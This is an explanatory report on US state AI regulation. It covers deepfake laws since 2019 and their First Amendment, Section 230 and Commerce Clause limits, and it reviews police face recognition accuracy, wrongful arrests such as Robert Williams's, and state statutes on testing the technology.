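# State AI laws in the United States: deepfake crimes, bias audits and limits on automated decisions

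## What states may regulate, and the legal tests that decide

Since 2019, American states have passed three main kinds of law on artificial intelligence. The first covers deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that software has made or altered to show people doing or saying things they did not. Most of these laws cover either sexual deepfakes, which show an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without consent, or election deepfakes, which show a candidate or official and circulate in connection with an election. The second kind regulates the software that employers use to screen applicants and that police use to match faces or estimate risk. The best-known hiring rule, which comes from New York City, not a state, requires a yearly bias audit to test whether a tool selects groups such as men and women at different rates. The third kind limits automated decisions about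 medical treatment, insurance, credit, housing and similar matters.

Deepfake laws are the most widespread of these laws. In January 2026, Ballotpedia's tracker *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* listed 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, though some of those laws cover only images of children, and 28 states with laws on election deepfakes.

States have moved first largely because Congress has not passed a general AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found only narrower federal provisions. In January 2026 the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described national AI policy as consisting mainly of executive orders. Older federal statutes on job discrimination, lending and fraud still apply when a company uses software, but their drafters did not have such tools in mind. States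 need no special grant of power to regulate AI because they hold a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents.

### Who enforces these laws

A state can make the forbidden act a crime, as Alabama did with election deepfakes. A first offense there is a misdemeanor and a repeat offense is a felony, with an exemption for people who attach a disclaimer, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a law firm's table of state statutes. A state can also authorize civil penalties, which an attorney general typically seeks in court for each violation. A California law on automated decisions at work, which takes effect in July 2027, sets the penalty at $500 per violation, while an Alabama data law that lets people opt out of some fully automated decisions allows up to $15,000.

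Agencies can also enforce these laws. A labor or consumer department may be able to fine a company through its own proceedings, and a licensing body can discipline the professionals it licenses. California leaves enforcement of its 2027 rules on software that aids clinical decisions to the state medical board and other professional boards. Finally, a legislature can let the injured person sue. Arizona lets citizens and candidates sue over a digital impersonation published without their consent, mainly for a declaration or an order against the publisher. Damages are available only in some circumstances.

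A law's practical effect depends a good deal on who enforces it. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and must first find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. A victim can bring a private suit without any official taking an interest in the case, but has to pay for it. If a statute leaves enforcement to a single office, that office's staff and priorities limit what the law achieves.

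### Two kinds of discrimination

Laws on hiring software and automated decisions rely on the distinction in civil rights law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets a screening program to mark women down. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, whether or not anyone intended it. A program that has no information about sex may have a disparate impact if it marks down anyone with a gap in their work history and passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

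A gap in selection rates does not by itself make a practice illegal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. A bias audit measures only the gap, which is the first step in this analysis. Because it measures rates rather than intent, an audit can reveal a problem in a tool whose makers never meant to discriminate.

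### Free speech

The First Amendment protects photographs and videos as speech, along with making and distributing them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains. A deepfake law will therefore nearly always face a free speech test. A rule on how an employer may use a score to reject applicants mainly regulates conduct, and a court may need only a rational basis to uphold it. Such laws raise speech issues mostly through the notices and published results they require.

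A law is content-based if it regulates speech by its subject, topic or message. A ban on deceptive videos of candidates is content-based because it applies to videos based on what they show. Courts presume that such laws are invalid and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means and that no less restrictive means would work. The Supreme Court has accepted protecting the physical and psychological well-being of minors as a compelling interest. It also expects evidence of an actual problem. Governments rarely pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to content-neutral rules and to limits on advertising, is easier to satisfy. The interest need only be important or substantial, and the law need not be the least restrictive one available.

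The topic of the speech also matters. Political speech is at the core of the First Amendment, according to a separate briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the Supreme Court distinguishes matters of public concern from purely private ones. A fake speech by a governor is a matter of public concern, while a fake nude of a classmate is a private one.

Under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a deepfake does not lose First Amendment protection simply because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime under the Stolen Valor Act. The Supreme Court found the act unconstitutional by six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2012) reported. Justice Kennedy's opinion for four of the six, reproduced on the legal site FindLaw, lists the few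 historic categories of speech that governments may restrict for their content, among them incitement, obscenity, defamation, fraud, child pornography, true threats and speech integral to a crime. The list does not include false statements as such. Defamation and fraud involve some further legal harm, but the Stolen Valor Act punished falsity alone, whoever the listener was and whether or not the liar gained anything.

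Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed with the result on narrower grounds, applying intermediate scrutiny and objecting to the act's breadth. Breyer observed that other laws against false statements tend to have limits, such as requiring proof of specific harm to identifiable victims. Congress passed a narrower law in 2013. It covers lies about military service told to obtain money, property or other tangible benefits, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry on *United States v. Alvarez*.

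After *Alvarez*, drafters of deepfake laws have to justify those laws by the injury they address. For sexual deepfakes, they can point to a particular victim who did not consent. An election deepfake law often relies on harm to voters at large, which is much harder to prove, and it restricts speech about politics. Even a law limited to an unprotected category of speech can be unconstitutional. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a ban on "fighting words", an unprotected category, because the city had punished only those that expressed certain ideas.

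Many AI laws require people to say something, for example by labeling a synthetic video or telling applicants that software will score them. The First Amendment also limits such compelled speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) notes that laws compelling speech based on its content are presumptively unconstitutional, just like laws restricting it. Courts are more lenient toward business disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A requirement to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service generally needs only to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts also accept other state interests. A required notice that a chatbot is a machine fits *Zauderer* fairly well. A company can more easily challenge a requirement to publish a judgment about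 its own product, such as whether it is biased, by arguing that the judgment is more than plain fact. A mandatory label on a private citizen's political parody is not a business disclosure, so *Zauderer* would not apply.

Overbreadth and vagueness are separate objections. A law is overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. Even someone whose own speech the state could lawfully punish may raise this objection, because it is meant to protect other people whom the law might scare into silence. A successful challenge usually ends all enforcement of the law, but the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws. A court must now consider all of the law's applications, not just the most typical ones, decide which are unconstitutional, and weigh these against the valid ones.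 That rule applies to a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole. In an as-applied challenge, a speaker seeks protection only for a particular activity, and the state can usually keep enforcing the law against others.

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for groups on the sidewalk to behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by, because people differ in what annoys them. Words such as "deceptive" or "likely to harm a candidate's reputation" in a deepfake statute raise a similar question. Criminal statutes are at greater risk because courts tolerate more imprecision in laws that carry only civil penalties.

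### Section 230 and preemption

Section 230, a federal statute, limits how far states can regulate the platforms that host deepfakes. Titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, it says that no provider of an online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that another content provider supplies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the statute bars a claim if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Courts have generally understood publishing to include deciding whether to post, alter or take down content, so a state law that makes a platform liable for leaving up a user's deepfake is likely to conflict with Section 230.

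Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own content, so someone who makes and posts a deepfake cannot use it as a defense. A company also loses the immunity if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material, and many courts ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A site that stores a fake nude uploaded by a user looks like a host, while a company whose own software generates the image from a user's photo and typed request looks much more like a co-creator. The company can still argue that the user chose what to make.

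A state cannot avoid Section 230 simply by making it a crime to host a deepfake. Federal criminal law is exempt from the section, as are intellectual property claims and certain sex trafficking claims and prosecutions, but state criminal law has no general exemption. States may enforce laws that are consistent with the section, but no one may impose liability under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it.

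The clause on inconsistent state laws is an example of express preemption. Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that preemption can also be implied, when a federal statute's structure and purpose show that Congress intended to displace state law. For example, a state law may conflict with the federal one, or Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states.

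Either way, preemption requires a federal law. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, makes this point about President Trump's December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a president's preference for a different policy does not displace a state statute. Agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given them.

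### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted, and lawyers call that limit the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors. Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

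How much of that second rule remains is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) analyzes *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. All nine justices nevertheless refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that in effect control business elsewhere. They split on balancing, with six concluding that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits and five that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost anyway because Justice Barrett, one of the five, did not believe judges could weigh economic costs against a moral interest.

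After *Ross*, a state AI law that applies equally to local and outside companies is hard to defeat on this ground. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, suggests that a law would probably be struck down if it burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones to give them an advantage. Courts in the early internet era worried that a website could not tell where its visitors were, so one state's rule would become a rule for the whole country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that companies can now locate users and switch features on and off state by state. This argument works well for online services, though it borrows from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a First Amendment case, and it has less force where a rule governs how a developer trains a single model that it then sells everywhere. *Ross* also did not settle what happens when two states impose contradictory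 requirements.

### Preliminary injunctions

Opponents of a new law often sue before anyone has enforced it and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the lawsuit continues. The test comes from a Supreme Court ruling on Navy sonar, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces as *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The party asking for the order must show four things:

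- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- it is likely, and not just possibly going, to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that it injured whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged, holding that the Navy's need to train and the public's interest in national defense outweighed even a likely injury to the animals. The Court therefore saw no need to consider whether the groups were right about the law.

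A judge may likewise deny an injunction against an AI statute because the plaintiff waited too long, faces no real threat of enforcement or has shown no irreparable harm. The law then stays in force without any ruling on whether it is valid. But in free speech cases, courts usually treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, so the decision depends mostly on whether the plaintiff is likely to succeed.

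A decision to grant a preliminary injunction is provisional too. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), drivers won a preliminary injunction before their case became moot. They could not recover attorney's fees as the winning side because no court had conclusively resolved their claims, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding. Only a final judgment resolves claims conclusively, and either side can usually appeal it.

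## 2019: the first deepfake laws and the privacy crimes behind them

The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user with that screen name posted pornographic videos that put the faces of famous actresses on other women's bodies. In 2018 the filmmaker Jordan Peele voiced a fake video of Barack Obama. Commentators often used the clip to show what the software could do, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019). Another law firm, Greenberg Glusker (2020), cited a cybersecurity company's finding that the number of deepfake videos online rose 84% between December 2018 and July 2019.

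In May 2019 someone slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed to slur her words. California lawmakers feared that clips like it could sabotage an election, according to Government Technology's *California Considers Deepfake Ban for Election Integrity*. Because the edit didn't require artificial intelligence, a law that covered only AI would have missed it.

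Ballotpedia dates the first U.S. Senate bills on deepfakes to 2018 and the first state bills to 2019. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state bills, found that California, Texas and Virginia were the first states to enact laws. Virginia extended a privacy crime to cover deepfakes, Texas added a campaign offense, and California gave victims and candidates new grounds to sue.

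### Virginia

Virginia acted first, in March 2019, by amending a 2014 law against sharing nude images. That law made it a crime to "maliciously" disseminate or sell a nude image of another person with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, if the offender knew or had reason to know that he had no authority to do so. It covered images "created by any means whatsoever", but a defendant could still argue that a composite did not depict "another person" because the body belonged to a stranger or to nobody.

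The Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) removed that argument. "Another person" now includes someone whose image the offender used to create or alter a picture, if the offender meant to depict an actual person and viewers can recognize that person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The offense is a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail. The law applies year-round and has no exemption for news or satire, although the malice requirement excludes most of both. Internet providers are not liable for what their users send. Making a fake without sharing it is not an offense under this section.

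### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 141 to 3. It applies to anyone who creates a "deep fake video" and causes it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker must also have created it "with the intent to deceive". The maximum penalty is a year in jail, according to the television station KEYT.

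The law seems to exclude people who only repost someone else's fake, because the offender must both create the video and cause its release. It also seems to exclude audio recordings and still images. The wording is broader in other respects. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence, although the sponsor's statement in the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill does. It also has no exemption for satire, news coverage or labeled videos, so a satirist would have to argue that the video was never meant to deceive anyone.

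### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on October 3, 2019, and neither created a crime. The election law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), prohibited distributing "materially deceptive" images, audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election. A recording is materially deceptive if someone has intentionally manipulated it so that a reasonable person would think it authentic and get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the original. The slowed Pelosi clip could have met this test if Pelosi had been a candidate on a California ballot at the time.

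To violate the law, the distributor must act with actual malice, a term from defamation law for knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The distributor must also intend to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. The candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution, and the case takes priority on the court's calendar. The candidate can also seek damages, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

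A speaker could avoid liability by adding a label saying that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated". The law exempted satire and parody, broadcasters that were paid to run an ad, and news outlets that clearly stated the doubts about the material. It did not affect Section 230. The legislature set the law to expire on January 1, 2023.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) lets people sue over sexual deepfakes. Someone who makes a deepfake and intentionally releases it is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown did not consent. Someone who shares a deepfake made by another person is liable only if they actually knew this. Consent means a signed agreement in plain language that describes the material.

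The victim can recover the defendant's profits and either actual damages or a sum set by statute, originally $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The victim can also recover punitive damages and attorney's fees. The exemptions cover reports of crimes, legal proceedings, matters of legitimate public concern, and works of political or newsworthy value, although a victim's fame does not by itself make a fake newsworthy. Unlike the election law, this one does not protect a person who labels the fake.

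### How courts upheld laws on real images

By 2019 most states had made it a crime to share real intimate images without consent, a practice often called revenge porn. Legislators later based most sexual deepfake crimes on these laws, so rulings on whether they are constitutional matter for deepfakes too. The high courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota heard the leading challenges and upheld all three laws.

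Vermont's law punishes a person who knowingly discloses a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without consent and with intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce. The disclosure must also be one that would harm a reasonable person, according to Justia's summary of *Vermont v. VanBuren*. Rebekah VanBuren was charged after she posted on Facebook nude photographs that another woman had sent to Anthony Coon. A trial judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that civil penalties might have protected privacy with less restriction on speech.

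The Vermont Supreme Court decided *State v. VanBuren* in two stages. In 2018 it declined to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, but upheld the law under strict scrutiny. The court found a compelling interest in preventing serious harm from disclosures that have nothing to do with public debate. It also thought the law narrow enough, since the state must prove that the defendant intended harm and knew the person had not consented. In dissent, Justice Marilyn Skoglund objected to the state "protecting people from their own folly", as Courthouse News reported.

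VanBuren nevertheless won in 2019, when the Vermont Supreme Court held that the state had offered no evidence from which a jury could find that the woman reasonably expected the pictures to stay private. The state had conceded that she and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent them.

In Illinois, Bethany Austin found nude photographs of a neighbor on an iPad that shared an account with her fiancé's phone, as JOLT Digest's *People v. Austin* recounts. The couple split up, and the fiancé told friends and relatives that Austin was crazy and would not cook or clean, according to a Cato Institute brief (2020). Austin sent them a letter giving her side, with the photographs enclosed. Prosecutors charged her with a felony.

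The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two in *People v. Austin* (2019). It applied only intermediate scrutiny because the majority considered the law content-neutral and because the law concerned purely private matters, which receive less First Amendment protection. The majority reasoned that the law was content-neutral because it depended on how a person obtained an image and whether the subject had agreed to its release. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the majority found that the law closely fit the harm and posed little risk to legitimate speech. Illinois did not require an intent to harm, so Austin's wish to defend her reputation did not excuse her.

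The Cato Institute argued that the court had chosen the wrong test. The objection is strong because a law that singles out sexual images looks content-based. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court avoided that dispute over which standard applied by concluding that the state's law would pass even strict scrutiny. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found sexual images of her with another man, and sent them to others. Minnesota, like Illinois, did not require an intent to harm for the basic offense, so the court relied on the statute's other limits. The law covered only identifiable people who had not consented and had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and it exempted material in the public interest.

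### Does the reasoning cover a fake?

All three cases concerned a real photograph or video made in private. The Vermont court had pointed to the growth of lawsuits for invasion of privacy, and the classic version of that claim covers the exposure of private facts. A sexual deepfake discloses nothing true, since its maker may start from a public yearbook portrait and the body is invented or belongs to someone else. Synthetic sexual images have often fallen outside privacy claims for this reason, according to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

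VanBuren eventually won because the woman, who had sent a real nude photograph to a man she was not dating, could not show a reasonable expectation of privacy. It is hard to see how someone could show one in a public portrait. The Illinois reasoning also fits deepfakes poorly, because it depended on how the defendant obtained the image. And *Alvarez* is an obstacle for a state that defends its law as a ban on lies.

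The reply is that the injury to the victim does not depend on whether the image is real. A viewer who believes a fake will treat the person shown much as if the image were real, and the harassment, humiliation and lost work can be the same. Consent is missing in both cases. American privacy law has also long allowed claims for portraying a person in a false light or exploiting a person's likeness, and neither claim requires that a secret was revealed. *Alvarez* left room for laws against falsehoods that injure particular people, and a fake nude of a private citizen contributes no more to public debate than a real one.

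This second argument is the better one when the fake is convincing and its maker means to hurt the person shown. Virginia's law requires malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, which brings it close to the Vermont statute that passed strict scrutiny. The argument fits a labeled fake less well, because such a fake neither deceives viewers nor reveals anything private. California does not accept a disclaimer as a defense, which makes sense only if the wrong lies in using someone's likeness sexually without permission. That may well be a serious wrong, but the courts that ruled on real images did not have to decide whether it justifies restricting speech. Fakes of public figures raise a further problem. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken it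 as fact.

### Images of children who do not exist

States have more room to act against sexual images of children. Under *New York v. Ferber* (1982), they may ban child pornography even if it is not legally obscene, because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. In 1996 Congress also banned images that only appeared to show a minor, including pictures generated entirely by computer. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that the abuse that justified *Ferber* was absent when no child took part. The ban was also broad enough to threaten serious films about teenage sexuality, even if adults played the parts.

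The government had argued that such images could encourage abusers and that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but left open whether better technology might one day strengthen the government's case. Image generators have since made that question much more pressing.

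*Ashcroft* did not decide whether the government may ban altered pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law. The Court did say that these pictures affect real children's interests and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. A law against turning a classmate's photograph into a fake nude is therefore much easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law against an image of an invented child.

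WashU Law's guide to state laws, *Explicit Images*, contrasts an Arizona law that requires an actual minor with Texas's S.B. 20 of 2025, which does not. Texas limited its offense to obscene material, which *Ashcroft* left states free to prohibit, so prosecutors must also prove obscenity, which is often difficult.

### The 2019 laws since then

Virginia's law remains in force, and in 2024 the legislature extended it to obscene images that do not expose the genitals, buttocks or breasts (Code of Virginia, *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*). The Code's *Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another* lets victims sue for damages whether or not prosecutors bring charges.

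California's 2019 law let people sue over sexual deepfakes, but it applied to part of an "audiovisual work", which left doubt about single still pictures. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) extended the law to visual works generally and raised the maximum statutory damages to $50,000, or $250,000 for malice.

California's 2019 election law was due to expire in 2023, but legislators extended it to 2027. In September 2026 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) extended it again, to January 1, 2031. Before that second extension, a federal judge had ruled that a broader California election law from 2024 failed strict scrutiny. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686 (Berman)* (2026), an analysis of the extension, found no reason to think the 2019 law was also at risk. That seems too confident. The 2019 law is narrower and exempts satire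 without requiring a label, but it still restricts political speech by its content, so it would probably face the same test.

*Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019), a TribTalk commentary published soon after the law took effect, predicted that it would fail in court because of *Alvarez*. The closest ruling so far is *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), in which the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down the adjacent subsection, which made it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message. Stafford, a Democratic activist, had sent text messages that seemed to come from a conservative campaign.

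The court accepted that preventing some kinds of campaign dishonesty is a compelling interest. But it objected that an intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" describes almost all political speech, including true statements and parody. The deepfake offense contains the same phrase. The best argument for upholding the offense is that it also requires a false depiction and an intent to deceive, which the other subsection did not.

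In 2025 State Representative James Talarico proposed removing the 30-day window through the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2795*, but it remained in the law. A separate bill to require labels on political ads made with AI passed the House and stalled in the Senate, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Talarico then ran for the U.S. Senate and was the target of a deepfake ad that ran too far ahead of the election for the law to apply.

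On September 19, 2026, 45 days before the election, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over two AI-generated videos posted by the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Goodwin pointed out that in-person early voting would start on October 19, exactly 30 days after the complaint, and that mail ballots would go out soon. Patrick's spokesman called the videos obvious parody and said the campaign had not published any of them within 30 days of the election. The campaign's posts came down the next day.

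## Since 2019: rules for police face recognition and risk scores

In 2019, the year of the first deepfake laws, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Such rules raise few free speech problems because they restrict what the government does, not what people say. The arguments have been about how often the software is wrong, whether it is wrong more often for some groups, and how officers use its results.

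### How a search produces candidates

A police search starts with a probe photo, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a string of numbers called a template and compares it with the template of every photo in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driver's licenses. Each comparison produces a similarity score. In the slide presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that tests these programs, describes two ways to use the scores. A fully automated system accepts a match only if it scores above a set threshold. An investigative system can work without a threshold, returning the highest-scoring faces, perhaps eight, for a person to review.

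A search without a threshold returns a ranked list even if the culprit's photo is not in the gallery. Everyone on that list is then innocent, and the top candidate may closely resemble the culprit because the software picks the most similar face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so an officer cannot tell from the score how likely a match is.

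A false negative is a failure to link two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a link between photos of two different people. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the software's threshold for a match. At a rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million photos will turn up about 12 wrong people on average. A higher threshold reduces that number but makes the software miss more real matches.

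In a 2019 study, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. In comparisons of one photo with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher false positive rates. NIST also found more false positives among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults. But some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces, and the algorithms with the smallest gaps in searches were also among the most accurate.

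*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that NIST identified six suppliers of search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association, the vendors' trade group that published the paper, argues that no supplier could have achieved this if bias were inherent in the technology. That is a fair answer to the claim that all face recognition is biased, but it helps a suspect only if the local police department bought one of those products and keeps it up to date.

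Face recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, but some products still have large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Grother reports that one algorithm, comparing photos of different men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, had a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for pairs from Ghana. NIST's explanation of its search results, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women. Some of that gap arose because the test gallery held about three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for Eastern European women, which gallery size cannot explain because the gallery held fewer West African women. NIST also cites a case in which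 the gap was no more than threefold.

False positives can occur even with excellent photos, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says they can differ between groups because the training photos included too few people from one group. False negatives depend more on how the photo was taken, for example whether dark skin was poorly lit. NIST used high-quality probe photos to measure the differences between groups in its search tests. Police often have only a blurry still, and Grother's slides show that very low resolution can itself produce false matches.

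### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's account in Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. Someone had stolen watches from a Shinola store in 2018, and a face recognition search using a still from the store's video had produced Williams's driver's license photo. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked Williams out of a photo lineup.

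The lineup added very little corroboration, because the software had already chosen someone who resembled the man in the video, and a person who knew the thief only from that video was likely to choose him too. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes the lawsuit, which alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application and that the city had no policy on face recognition. The ACLU of Michigan says that Detroit police wrongly arrested three people, all of them Black, after face recognition searches.

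Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported for the Associated Press. The city did not admit liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), changes how police may use a match:

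- Officers may not make an arrest or seek a warrant on a match alone, or on a match plus a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- They need an independent reason to put a suspect in a lineup at all. The lineup must use a real eyewitness and an officer who does not know which person is the suspect, and it may not include a photo that came from the search.
- They may search only still images, and only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. The theft in Williams's case would not qualify.
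- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. The report must disclose flaws in the probe photo and any edits to it, and say how many other photos of the candidate the database holds.

The last of these disclosures is useful because a true match should usually bring up the person's other photos too. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors if it found no independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. In *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024), Detroit police said they had already adopted a specific policy after Williams's arrest, with three independent approvals.

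CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that police ran a search. In September 2026, a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail was suing over her arrest, which she blames on North Dakota police who allegedly treated a match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made the same mistake, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

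A federal judge in Kentucky addressed this mistake in November 2026. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith let Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed, finding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from such suits. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches as leads only. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the detective may still show that he did more checking than the complaint alleges. If other judges agree, a match alone will not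 justify an arrest even in states without a face recognition statute.

### What the state statutes test

In 2024, Maryland became the 13th state to restrict police face recognition, according to the Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Four of these laws differ in how they handle errors. A bias test for face recognition compares error rates between groups, unlike a hiring audit, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from each group.

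| State | What the law tests | Who runs the test | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (2020) | Accuracy and unfair differences between groups | Independent testers, if any come forward; the agency tests the tool in operation | The vendor has 90 days to plan a remedy |
| Colorado (2022) | Accuracy and unfair differences between groups | Independent testers and the agency | The law calls for a plan to reduce the differences |
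| Virginia (2022 to June 2026) | 98% true positives and minimal variation between groups | NIST | The state could not approve the tool |
| Maryland (2024) | Nothing | Nobody | No rule |

Washington's law requires agencies to make vendors open their software to independent tests, through an interface the vendor chooses. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations*, the tests can compare groups by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age or disability. The law does not require anyone to run the tests. A vendor that gets a bad result must respond only if it reasonably accepts the method as valid. *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the statute has no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to the tests.

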